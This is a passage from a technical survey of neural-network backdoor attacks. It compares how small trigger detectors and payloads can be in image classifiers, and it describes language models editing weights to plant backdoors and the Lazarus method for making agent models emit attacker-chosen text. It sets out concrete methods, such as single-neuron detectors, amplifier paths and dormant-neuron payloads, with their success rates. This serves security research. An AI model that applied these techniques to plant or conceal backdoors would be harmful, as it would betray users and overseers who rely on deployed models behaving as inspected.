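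Qi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to both the lost path and false positives.

The set-up gives some idea of how much each cause matters. All ten runs of an architecture used the same trained detector path, whose output for a given image did not change between runs, so its false positives were the same each time. Differences between runs must therefore come mostly from the lost path, although hosts can also differ in how easily a false positive changes their answer. False positives can hardly explain the ResNet-110 that fell to 27.88%, since the same detector went into nine other hosts and the median drop was 3.45 points.

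Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, make it possible to measure separately the accuracy lost by deleting part of the host. Their attack also overwrites one neuron (or one channel) per layer, but they calculate the new weights directly instead of training them. They counted how many ordinary test images activated this path. They also proved that if an image does not activate it, the altered host gives exactly the same output as a host with the path's neurons deleted. If no test image activates the path, the whole drop in clean accuracy must come from the deletion.

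| Data | Host | Clean accuracy before | After | Drop (points) | Ordinary images that activated the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | One hidden layer of 32 neurons | 96.49% | 95.51% | 0.98 | 0 of 10,000 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0.04 | 0 of 12,630 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.22% | 91.67% | 0.55 | 0 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0.83 | 0 of 10,000 |
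| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% | 2.62 | 0 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% | 2.68 | 0 of 50,000 |

ResNet-101 thus lost a net 1,340 correct answers on ImageNet even though the detector had no false positives. Cao and colleagues call their accuracy losses, all under three percentage points, negligible. They suspect that the ImageNet losses are larger because the task is more complex, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter. The digit classifier, the simplest case, has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, and losing one of them reduced its correct answers by 98 in 10,000.

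For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the loss of 0.55 points is of the same order as the drops of 0.24 and 0.31 under subnet replacement, so the lost path alone could account for those drops. For ResNet-101, the 2.68 points that Cao and colleagues report are about half the median drop of 5.68 under subnet replacement. The rest may come from false positives. It may also be chance, since they give a single result for this host and the drop depends on which neurons the attacker overwrites.

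Subnet replacement therefore does not support the claim that trojan modules in general leave accuracy unchanged. The drop was small in wide hosts and large in compact ones, and even a perfect detector would not have removed it. Attacks that edit existing weights in other ways also reduce accuracy. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.5% to 97.3% for a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This architecture had the smallest losses of the three in the study, below 1.5 points on all three datasets. The trigger worked on only 70.8% of traffic signs.

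### Printed triggers and photo filters

A path one channel wide was enough to detect a patch placed directly in the image file. Qi and colleagues needed wider paths for harder triggers, which gives some evidence of how detector size depends on the task. The table applies each width to VGG-16, assuming the path has the same width in all thirteen convolutional layers.

| Width of the path | Trigger | Detector parameters | Zeroed weights |
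|---|---|---|---|
| 1 channel | Patch in the image file | 148 | 70,632 |
| 2 channels | Printed patch photographed by a camera | 512 | 140,832 |
| 3 channels | Photo filter over the whole image | 1,092 | 210,600 |

The parameter count grows faster than the width because a wider path has more filters, and each filter also takes input from every channel of the path in the previous layer.

For the printed patch, Qi and colleagues trained the detector on images in which they had randomly moved, rotated, scaled, tilted and brightened the trigger. They then photographed the printed patch in real scenes, for example next to a keyboard, on a T-shirt and behind a beer glass. The host assigned all twelve photographs they show, from six scenes, to the attacker's class, "cock". Its confidence was 100% for eleven of them and 64% for the other, a photograph of the beer glass. Qi and colleagues present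 these as typical examples, so they do not give a success rate.

This task is still much harder than TrojanNet's, which involves exact pixel values at a fixed place. A convolutional path applies its filters across the whole image, so it can respond to a trigger that has moved. A path two channels wide can do the task, which suggests that a detector does not need to be large to tolerate changes in position, angle and lighting.

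A photo filter that changes the colours of the whole image was much harder to detect. Even with three channels, Qi and colleagues had to trade attack success against clean accuracy. Their results ranged from 92% attack success with 63% clean accuracy to 18% attack success with 70% clean accuracy. Judging by these accuracies, the host seems to have been VGG-16 on ImageNet, which classifies about 71% of images correctly when unaltered.

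The filter experiment also separates the two causes of accuracy loss. The host loses a path of the same width at both extremes, so the seven-point difference must come mainly from false positives. That is plausible for this trigger, because some ordinary photographs already have colours like those the filter produces, and no detector could distinguish them from filtered photographs by colour alone.

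The host's architecture determines the shape of the path, and thirteen layers of three channels each may be a poor way to use 1,092 parameters. A detector with more channels and fewer layers might do better at the same size, so recognising the filter may not take more than 1,092 parameters.

For the same reason, the 148 parameters for the simple patch are not a minimum. The path has thirteen convolutional layers because VGG-16 has thirteen, whether or not the patch requires that many. A one-channel path through all 109 convolutional layers of ResNet-110 would detect the same patch with about 1,000 weights, compared with 135 in VGG-16.

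## Detectors made of a single neuron

Subnet replacement needs at least one filter in every layer of the host, however simple the trigger. Three other attacks detect the trigger with a single neuron. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds one new neuron to the host. Cao and colleagues rewrite one neuron in the first layer and amplify its output along a path through the later layers. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites one neuron, but puts the payload in the chip that runs the network.

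### LoneNeuron: 32 bits of the feature map

LoneNeuron's trigger is a pattern in the output of the host's first convolutional layer, not in the pixels. In the traffic-sign classifier that Liu and colleagues used, this output, called the feature map, has 32 channels of 30 × 30 values, or 28,800 numbers. The module reads 32 of these numbers, always from the same positions, and extracts one bit from each. It responds only if the 32 bits match a pattern that the attacker chose.

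The bit is usually the sixth binary digit after the point. To find it, the module multiplies the number by 64, drops the fractional part and checks whether the result is odd. For example, 0.40 becomes 25.6 and then 25, which is odd, so the bit is 1. A value of 0.42 becomes 26.88 and then 26, so the bit is 0. A change of less than 0.02 can flip the bit, although it hardly affects how the host classifies the image.

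The 32 bits go to a threshold neuron with one weight per bit and a bias. Its output is above zero if all 32 bits match and exactly zero otherwise.

When the neuron fires, the module multiplies the neuron's output by many further weights and adds the results to the feature map. Liu and colleagues trained these write-back weights with the host frozen, so that the host's remaining layers would assign the altered feature map to the attacker's class. Unlike TrojanNet's payload, which acts directly on the output, LoneNeuron's acts near the input and depends on the host's layers to produce the wrong answer.

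| Part | Task | Parameters in the traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bit extraction | Takes 32 numbers from fixed places and finds one bit of each | 0 |
| Neuron | Checks whether all 32 bits match | 33 |
| Write-back | Changes the feature map when the neuron fires | 28,800, or about 280 without the smallest weights |

Liu and colleagues count 313 added weights for the traffic-sign classifier, which has about 560,000 weights, and 5,267 for AlexNet, which has about 61 million. If these totals include the neuron's own 33 parameters, the write-back has 280 weights in the traffic-sign classifier and 5,234 in AlexNet.

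However, their published example has one write-back weight for every number in the feature map, or 28,800 for the traffic-sign classifier. The totals probably leave out weights that were close to zero after training. Liu and colleagues write that most of the write-back weights are below 0.001, and that the attack still works every time with 99% of them removed. One per cent of 28,800 is 288, which is close to 280.

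Whether LoneNeuron is smaller than TrojanNet depends on whether you count neurons or parameters. Liu and colleagues compare LoneNeuron's one neuron with TrojanNet's 32. But a TrojanNet with a single trigger has 361 parameters, only slightly more than LoneNeuron adds to the traffic-sign classifier and about a fifteenth of what it adds to AlexNet. Nearly all of LoneNeuron's weights are in the write-back, whose size depends on the host's feature map rather than on how hard the trigger is to recognise.

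The payload could be much smaller. Liu and colleagues note that the neuron's output could go straight to the end of the network, as in TrojanNet, which would make the module easier to train. The payload might then need only one weight, leading to the attacker's class, which would bring the total to 34 parameters.

### The detection work done in code

LoneNeuron's detector has only 33 parameters because ordinary code does part of the detection before the neuron receives its input. The sixth bit of a number switches between 0 and 1 at every step of 1/64, or 63 times as the number rises from 0 to 1. A ReLU neuron changes slope only once, at its threshold. A single layer of ReLU neurons would need two neurons to produce a steep ramp for each switch, or about 126 for each of the 32 numbers. A deeper network could use fewer, but still many more than one. The code computes the bit with a multiplication,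 a rounding and a remainder, none of which has trained parameters.

The positions of the 32 numbers are also stored in the code. Liu and colleagues considered storing them in weights instead, with a mask over the whole feature map, and estimate that this would enlarge a ResNet for CIFAR-10 by 1.2% and a vision transformer by 0.35%. Their CIFAR-10 host, a ResNet-18, has about 11.2 million parameters, so 1.2% is roughly 134,000, or 4,000 times as many as the neuron has. This is close to two weights for each of the 65,536 numbers in the host's feature map, probably one to select the input and one for the write-back.

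Nearly all of the selecting weights would be zero, since only 32 numbers matter. The same detector can therefore have 33 parameters if code does the selection, or more than 65,000 if weights do. Code would still have to extract the bits in the larger version.

### No measured loss in ten image classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of data and host network. Adding the neuron left clean accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, and the trigger worked every time.

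| Data | Host | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Small convolutional network | 99.42% | 99.42% | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Small convolutional network | 98.41% | 98.41% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.59% | 92.59% | 100% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.51% | 56.51% | 100% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 69.76% | 100% |
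| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 69.02% | 69.02% | 100% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNetV2 | 85.81% | 85.81% | 100% |
| LFW (faces) | Inception-ResNet | 99.80% | 99.80% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 81.07% | 81.07% | 100% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 83.62% | 83.62% | 100% |

The clean accuracy losses are zero because the host's weights stay unchanged and the write-back adds exactly zero to the feature map unless all 32 bits match. If the bits of ordinary images behave like coin flips, about one image in 4.3 billion matches by chance. In contrast, TrojanNet's sigmoid outputs are always slightly above zero.

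Liu and colleagues measured the attack success rate by testing each host 100 million times, using 1,000 images, 1,000 patterns for each image and, for each pattern, 100 different sets of pixel changes that produce it. The rate was 100% whether they trained the module on a few images from the host's training data or on random images. They also gave hosts several such neurons, up to one per class, each with its own pattern. The rate stayed at 100%, and the neurons did not interfere with one another.

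The attack worked less well on speech. Liu and colleagues placed the neuron behind the first convolutional layer of Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, to replace chosen words in its transcript. Clean accuracy did not fall, but the attack changed only 73.9% of the words as intended on the AN4 recordings and 75.4% on LibriSpeech. They attribute this to not training the module aggressively in this complex network.

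The payload was probably the weak part. Matching 32 bits is no harder in a recording than in a photograph, but the write-back has to make all the later layers produce one particular word, so the attack can often fail even if the detector never misses the trigger.

The exact match that prevents false positives also makes the trigger fragile. JPEG compression discards fine detail and usually destroys the pattern. When Liu and colleagues put triggers into already compressed images and compressed them again, only about 10% of the triggers survived. Retraining the first convolutional layer also disables the trigger, because the same image then produces different bits. The attack works only on image files, because a camera would not reproduce such small differences.

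### The Data-Free Backdoor Attack: one neuron and an amplifier

Cao and colleagues also detect the trigger with a single neuron, but they take it from the host. They pick a random neuron in the first layer, set its weights to zero for all pixels outside the trigger's area, and leave its other weights unchanged. They choose a trigger that suits these weights. The attack therefore needs neither training nor data.

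They then set the neuron's bias so that its output for the trigger is a small number λ, usually 0.1. For any other image, the output is

s(x) = max(0, λ − Σ |w_n (x_n − δ_n)|)

Here x_n are the pixel values in the trigger's area, δ_n are the corresponding values in the trigger, and w_n are the neuron's weights. The sum measures how far the image is from the trigger, and the neuron fires only if that distance is less than λ.

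Suppose the trigger has 16 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and each weight has a size of 0.2. An ordinary image that differs from the trigger by 0.5 at every pixel has a distance of 16 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.6, far above 0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. The neuron fires only if the image differs from the trigger by less than about 0.03 per pixel on average, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A photograph of a printed trigger would almost certainly differ by more. Cao and colleagues placed their triggers directly in the image files.

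An output of 0.1 would hardly change the host's answer. The attack therefore uses one neuron in each later layer to multiply it by a constant, so that it reaches 100 at the end of the path. The attack adds this amount to the score of the attacker's class and subtracts it from the scores of all other classes. In a network with a single hidden layer, the constant is 1,000. Even a response of 0.004 from the first neuron would then give the attacker's class a lead of 8, which is usually enough to change the answer. Most false positives would therefore change the host's answer.

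The number of parameters the attack changes depends on the host network. The smallest host has 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, with 25,450 parameters in total. For a trigger of 4 × 4 pixels, its detector has 16 weights and a bias, and the attack changes only the bias. The attack also sets the neuron's other 768 input weights to zero and rewrites the 10 weights that connect it to the outputs, so 779 parameters change, or 3.1% of the network.

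In VGG-16, the detector is a first-layer filter with 27 weights and a bias. Each of the other twelve convolutional layers then needs a filter that takes input only from the path, which means rewriting 33,408 weights, all but twelve of them to zero. Subnet replacement sets more than twice as many weights to zero in the same layers (70,632) because it also cuts the connections from the path to the rest of the host. The single-neuron method can leave those connections in place because they carry only zeros while the path is inactive.

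The attack success rate was 100% in all ten combinations of data and host, and clean accuracy fell by 0.02 to 2.68 points. Only one image activated the path in 185,260 tests with ordinary images, so nearly all of this loss comes from the replaced neurons.

Cao and colleagues also varied λ and the trigger size on handwritten digits. A larger λ makes the neuron accept images further from the trigger, so ordinary images began to set off the path and clean accuracy fell. Triggers as small as 2 × 2 pixels still worked every time, and a detector for one that size has only four nonzero weights and a bias. Digits are an easy case, though, because they have plain backgrounds and strong contrast.

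They calculated the probability of a trigger occurring by accident if every pixel value were random and independent of the others. With 16 pixels, weights of at least 1 and λ = 1, it is at most about three in a billion. The calculation does not apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and a convolutional filter checks many places in each image. The count of activations in the tests is better evidence.

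### HAMLOCK: the payload in the chip

Amgain and colleagues consider networks that run on single-purpose chips, such as those in small devices, and assume that the chip's manufacturer is malicious. Their attack changes one neuron in the host network so that its output is positive only if the trigger is present. A small circuit added to the chip monitors this neuron. When the neuron fires, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's class above all others.

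When the threshold is zero, the first circuit only has to check the number's sign, which a computer stores as a single bit. For other thresholds, it compares eight bits that encode the number's rough size.

The attack has three versions. In the first, the attacker chooses a trigger to suit the weights of a first-layer neuron, as in the Data-Free Backdoor Attack. In the second, the trigger is fixed and the attacker changes the weights to suit it. The third uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers, and the circuit fires only if all three exceed their thresholds. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points, followed by the attack success rate on the altered chip.

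| Data | Host | One neuron, trigger fitted to weights | One neuron, weights fitted to trigger | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.1; 100% | 0.4; 100% | 0.0; 100% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.1; 100% | 1.0; 100% | 0.8; 96.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.2; 100% | 0.7; 100% | 0.2; 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.2; 100% | 1.7; 100% | 1.8; 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.3; 100% | 1.1; 100% | 1.3; 96.0% |
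| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 2.3; 100% | 2.6; 100% | 2.8; 93.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.9; 100% | 2.6; 100% | 0.8; 97.0% |

Amgain and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy negligible. They give the largest drop on ImageNet as 2.6 percentage points, but their results include a drop of 2.8. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, losing 1.9 points from a change to one neuron would mean about 950 fewer correct answers. In VGG-16, a first-layer filter has only 28 of the network's 138 million parameters. The share of parameters an attack changes is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy the host network will lose.

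The three-neuron version uses neurons that seem unimportant. Amgain and colleagues switched off each candidate in turn and selected it only if accuracy on 100 sample images fell by no more than 0.05%. One image in 100 is a full percentage point, so in practice they allowed no loss on the sample. The attack still lowered accuracy on the full test sets by up to 2.8 points, because a loss of one point per neuron can easily go undetected in a sample of 100 images.

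A neuron in a deeper layer also makes a worse detector. In an experiment with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a single neuron in a randomly chosen layer gave an attack success rate of 74%, against 100% for a neuron in the first layer. With nine neurons, the rate rose to 97.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.3%. A first-layer neuron receives the trigger's pixels directly, but earlier layers mix them with the rest of the image before they reach a deeper neuron.

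The attack works only with the altered chip. On ordinary hardware, the host assigned at most 0.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class, so a test of the network alone would measure an attack success rate close to zero even though the detector is in place.

The two circuits together take up 71 square micrometres in the version that monitors one neuron and 100 in the version that monitors three. The one-neuron version makes up 0.08% of the chip that Amgain and colleagues designed for VGG-16, but only about 0.003% of their ResNet-18 chip, which is 30 times larger.

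### What one neuron can detect

All three attacks show that one neuron can be enough to detect a trigger, but they differ in where the rest of the computation happens.

| Attack | Neurons | Detector parameters | Work outside the detector neuron | Clean accuracy drop (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoneNeuron | 1 added | 33 | Bit extraction in code, write-back weights, the host's later layers | 0.00 in ten image classifiers | 100% for images, 73.9% and 75.4% for speech |
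| Data-Free Backdoor Attack | 1 per layer rewritten | 17 in the smallest host, 28 in VGG-16 | Amplifier in the later layers | 0.02 to 2.68 | 100% |
| HAMLOCK, one neuron | 1 rewritten | At most 28 in VGG-16 | Threshold check and payload in the chip | 0.1 to 2.6 | 100% |

The three triggers are also easy to recognise. Each is a fixed pattern in the pixels or in the output of the first layer, so the neuron only has to measure how closely its inputs match that pattern. A sticker photographed from different angles and in different light has no such fixed pattern. Subnet replacement used 512 parameters to detect such a sticker, and a neuron that tolerates a difference of only eight brightness steps per pixel could not do it.

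A trigger detector can also be written into a network's code instead of being trained. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes hidden behaviour that comes from how a network's layers connect, uses only common components and survives retraining from scratch on a new dataset. Because retraining replaces all the weights, the behaviour cannot depend on values that an attacker stored in them. The number of weights the attacker added or changed could therefore be zero, even though the network still responds to the trigger. Comparing such a detector with a trained one would require counting its operations as well as its parameters.

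## Rewriting existing weights in small classifiers and language models

An attacker can also change only some of a network's weights and leave its architecture and code unchanged. Subnet replacement, an earlier attack of this kind, overwrites a complete path through the host. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), instead looked for neurons the host hardly used and adjusted their weights directly, without training, until they responded to the trigger. The attack success rate was at least 96% in all their altered image classifiers, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

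In 2026, researchers began to give this job to large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots.

### Five language models as editors

Wang and colleagues gave five language models the weights of a trained network to edit, along with a written description of a trigger and the answer it should produce. The models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent's Hy4.

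An editor could read and change the weights, but it received no examples from the task and could not run the network or compute gradients. It could consult public reference material for image classifiers and see the vocabulary for a language model. Wang and colleagues tested each network only after the editor had finished, and they gave the editor no results.

The smallest host was a handwritten-digit classifier with about 235,000 parameters, all in fully connected layers. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the lower right corner, and the attacker's target class was "0". All five editors succeeded, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99% each time.

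| Method | Weights changed | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 94.99% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 94.99% | 100% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 94.99% | 100% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 94.99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 94.99% | 100% |
| Training on poisoned data, for comparison | 214,748 | 95.19% | 99.82% |

The share of other digits that the classifier mistook for "0" also stayed the same, at 0.61%.

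### Six weights or 8,475

The largest of the five edits changed about 1,400 times as many weights as the smallest, although the starting network, the trigger and the measured results were the same. If Wang and colleagues had tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a reader might have concluded that this trigger requires thousands of weights. Each count is therefore only an upper bound on the number of weights required. This includes the smallest count, six, because nobody has ruled out an edit with five.

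The six changed weights are also too few to form a complete trigger detector on their own, since that would take one weight for each of the trigger's nine pixels and a connection to the output. The edit must either ignore some of the pixels or rely on weights that the classifier already had. The Data-Free Backdoor Attack uses existing weights in this way, and in its smallest host it changes only one of the detector's 17 parameters.

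The number of changed weights gives an upper bound on how many someone has to alter in one particular host network. A standalone detector would also need the weights that the edit left unchanged.

### A corner that is nearly always black

The digits are white strokes near the middle of a black image, so the lower right corner is black in nearly every picture. If the classifier stores black as 0, a weight on a corner pixel is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on those images, whatever its value. If an editor raises such a weight from 0.02 to 5, the change matters only when the white square is present. The pixel is then 1, and the weight adds 5 to the neuron's sum instead of 0.02.

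The counts in the study fit this explanation. Ordinary training, starting from a network no better than chance, left about 22,900 of the classifier's parameters unchanged. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, so a weight on a pixel that is black in every training image never changes. Some of the parameters may have stayed the same for other reasons, such as belonging to neurons that never became active.

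The total also fits a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, which would have 235,146 parameters. In that case, the nine corner pixels would have 9 × 256 = 2,304 weights in the first layer, and an editor could rewrite most of them with little risk to clean accuracy. This would explain how edits of about 1,000 weights could be as harmless as an edit of six. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed 8,475 weights, so it must have edited some elsewhere.

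A black corner also makes detection simple, since any brightness there reliably indicates the trigger. The written instructions were to keep answers unchanged when white pixels appeared elsewhere in the image, but the reported tests used only ordinary digits and digits with the full square. A detector that responded to a single white pixel in the corner would have scored just as well as one that checked all nine.

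Hong and colleagues also attacked classifiers of house numbers in street photographs. The lower right corner of these photographs is sometimes already white, so they put a blue square there instead of a white one. Wang and colleagues warn that six changes may not be enough for other triggers or other starting models.

### ResNet-18: more weights and lower accuracy

The second host was a ResNet-18 with about 11.2 million parameters that classified CIFAR-10 images. The trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the same corner, and the attacker's target class was "airplane". GPT-6 Astra changed 83,407 weights, or 0.75% of the network. The trigger worked on all test images, and clean accuracy fell by 1.43 points, from 91.96% to 90.53%.

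The architecture is probably one reason this edit needed so many more changes than the one in the digit classifier. ResNet-18 is convolutional, so none of its weights apply only to the corner, and a filter that responds to a white square there may also respond to a white cloud or a white car.

The results of the other editors can be used to estimate how much of the lost accuracy came from such false positives. Wang and colleagues report how often each altered network classified ordinary images from other classes as airplanes. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 such test images, so multiplying an increase in this rate by 9,000 gives the number of additional images classified as airplanes.

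| Editor | Clean accuracy after | Correct answers lost, of 10,000 | Extra images classified as "airplane" (approximate) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.53% | 143 | 60 | 100% |
| Kimi-V3 | 85.83% | 613 | 320 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.54% | 842 | 80 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.47% | 2,249 | 2,100 | 100% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 91.60% | 36 | 0 | 1.29% |

For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, false positives can explain nearly all of the loss. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they explain at most a tenth, so most of the loss must come from damage to weights the host needed for its normal task. Hy4's edit had no effect on triggered images, since the edited and unaltered networks both assigned 1.29% of them to "airplane".

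DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed only 29,769 weights, the fewest of the four successful editors, but did the most harm, so a small edit is not necessarily harmless. The editors had no photographs to test their work on. An attacker with photographs could have noticed that a network classified a quarter of all images as airplanes.

Training on poisoned data gave a clean accuracy of 90.67% and an attack success rate of 94.58%. GPT-6 Astra's edit therefore lowered accuracy about as much as ordinary poisoning did, although it changed fewer than a hundredth as many weights.

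### A language model that sorts news

The third host was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 494 million parameters. Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) to sort news articles into four categories. The trigger was one extra word at the end of the article, and the attacker's class was "Sports". The instructions to the model came after the article, so the word was always at about the same distance from the point where the model answered. The trigger is therefore roughly the text equivalent of an image patch that is always in the same corner.

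GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the model. The trigger worked on all 1,710 test articles that contained it. Clean accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a net loss of 22 correct answers in 7,600.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra edit two other versions of the same model:

| Starting model | Weights changed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, all weights trained | 119,300 | 94.79% | 94.50% |
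| Fine-tuned with a lighter method (LoRA) | 564,740 | 95.35% | 95.16% |
| Not fine-tuned | 352,228 | 72.70% | 73.40% |

The number of changed weights varied almost fivefold, although the editor, architecture and trigger were the same. The 0.7-point rise in the last row is probably not specific to the trojan, because a model that is wrong about more than a quarter of the articles can gain a few correct answers from almost any small change in its outputs.

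The other four editors failed on the fine-tuned model, with attack success rates between 0.88% and 3.45%, compared with 0.94% for the unaltered model. Hy4 changed 11.3 million weights, nearly a hundred times as many as GPT-6 Astra, without producing the behaviour. Kimi-V3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also reduced clean accuracy, to 80.73% and 75.52% respectively.

These figures describe the altered networks that the editors returned. Wang and colleagues do not have complete records of repeated requests, so the results do not show how often an editor would succeed if asked again.

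### One editor, eighteen runs

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the count varies when the editor stays the same. The editor was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that had failed on the news classifier. Liu, Xu and colleagues gave it more help than Wang and colleagues had, letting it run the host on several hundred labelled reviews, measure the effect of an edit and try again.

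The hosts were three language models with roughly 0.8 to 3 billion parameters that classified film or business reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a special character directly after the prompt's last word, meant to change "positive" to "negative". Over 18 runs, the attack success rate averaged 99.2%, and clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.29 points.

In 17 of the runs, the editor rewrote a whole weight matrix. One such edit, in the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3-3B, changed 22.47 million weights. In the remaining run, on Llama-3.2-1B, the editor rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. No answer to a clean review changed, and the trigger worked on 99.8% of film reviews and all business reviews. Unlike in ResNet-18, the smallest edit was also one of the cleanest.

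The edit was much simpler than the count of 22.47 million changed weights suggests. The editor added to each weight the product of two numbers, one for the weight's row and one for its column. The matrix has 2,048 rows and 11,008 columns, so about 13,000 numbers determine the whole change. A count of changed weights measures how widely an edit spreads through the host, which can be very different from how much information the edit contains.

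Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on near misses, such as the special character twice in a row or followed by a full stop. The editor's first attempts already worked on most triggered reviews, but they raised the error rate on near misses by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst case. After an average of about four versions per run, the increase was below 4 points. Much of the work therefore went into making the detector ignore inputs that resemble the trigger, an ability that tests on ordinary reviews do not measure.

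Clean accuracy was also a poor guide to how many answers had changed. When Llama-3.2-1B judged clean reviews of the kind the editor had not seen, its error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 answers per test had changed.

Most of the edits hardly affected other abilities. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 points, and the score on school mathematics problems fell by 0.91. The largest loss, 6.25 points or 32 of 512 mathematics problems, occurred in the only run where the editor chose a middle layer instead of the last one.

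### Lazarus: one neuron for each piece of text

In these language models, the payload only had to change which of a few possible answers the model chose. Lazarus, a method from Microsoft, makes a model write a whole text the attacker has chosen. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and credits its central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it in February 2026. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

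A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Lazarus reuses a separate neuron for each token of the chosen text. The first neuron raises the probability of the first token when the trigger is present, and each later neuron does the same for its own token once the previous one is in place. A text of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

The neurons come from the model's last hidden layer and are dormant, so switching them off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues found many such neurons, and in two of the three models they studied, they could switch off 128 together with very little effect. Subnet replacement, by contrast, overwrites a path whether or not the host model's predictions depend on it.

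The three models were Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. The number before the "B" is roughly the number of parameters in billions. All three can act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. The table gives results for two of them when the trigger appeared during a task.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
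| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The chosen text never appeared without the trigger. For Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the test included 2,169 ordinary transcripts, so the true rate of the text appearing without the trigger could still be up to about 0.14%.

Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates on recorded transcripts. For each token, they gave the model the correct earlier tokens and checked whether it predicted the next one. A model writing on its own could make an early mistake and never complete the text.

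They also measured Qwen3.6-27B's performance on ordinary tasks before and after the edit. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Test | Unaltered model | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger later in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 240 answers | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026, 240 answers | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
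| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 88 tasks | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Both altered models completed 37 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 41 for the unaltered one. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance. But five of the six scores fell and none rose, so the edit may have slightly reduced performance, though these tests are too small to confirm it.

### The payload grows and the detector does not

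Lazarus needs more neurons to output a longer text, but the trigger is no harder to recognise, because each neuron still makes its decision with a weighted sum of the numbers that reach the last layer. This fits the result in Llama-3.2-1B, where one neuron was enough for a one-word answer. In LoneNeuron, too, nearly all the added weights belonged to the payload.

In these models' gated design, a neuron has three lists of weights, two for its inputs and one for its output. Each list is as long as the vector that the model passes from layer to layer. The 6,144 weights in Llama-3.2-1B are one neuron's three lists of 2,048. If the vector in Nemotron-Terminal-8B has 4,096 numbers, which is common for a model of its size, seven neurons have about 86,000 weights, or roughly 0.001% of the model. A 14-token text would need twice as many.

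Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions, mainly that a weighted sum can separate triggered from ordinary contexts. They do not prove that fewer neurons would fail, so this count too is an upper bound. Each neuron also has to detect the trigger, so the seven neurons repeat part of the detection work.

The payload can be the harder part. In one experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, a single edit had to produce the same command in the different formats that different agent programs expect. It succeeded 75% and 26% of the time for two formats that were in the training examples, and 40% of the time for a third that was not. Having fewer than 40 triggered examples for each of the first two formats may also have lowered these rates.

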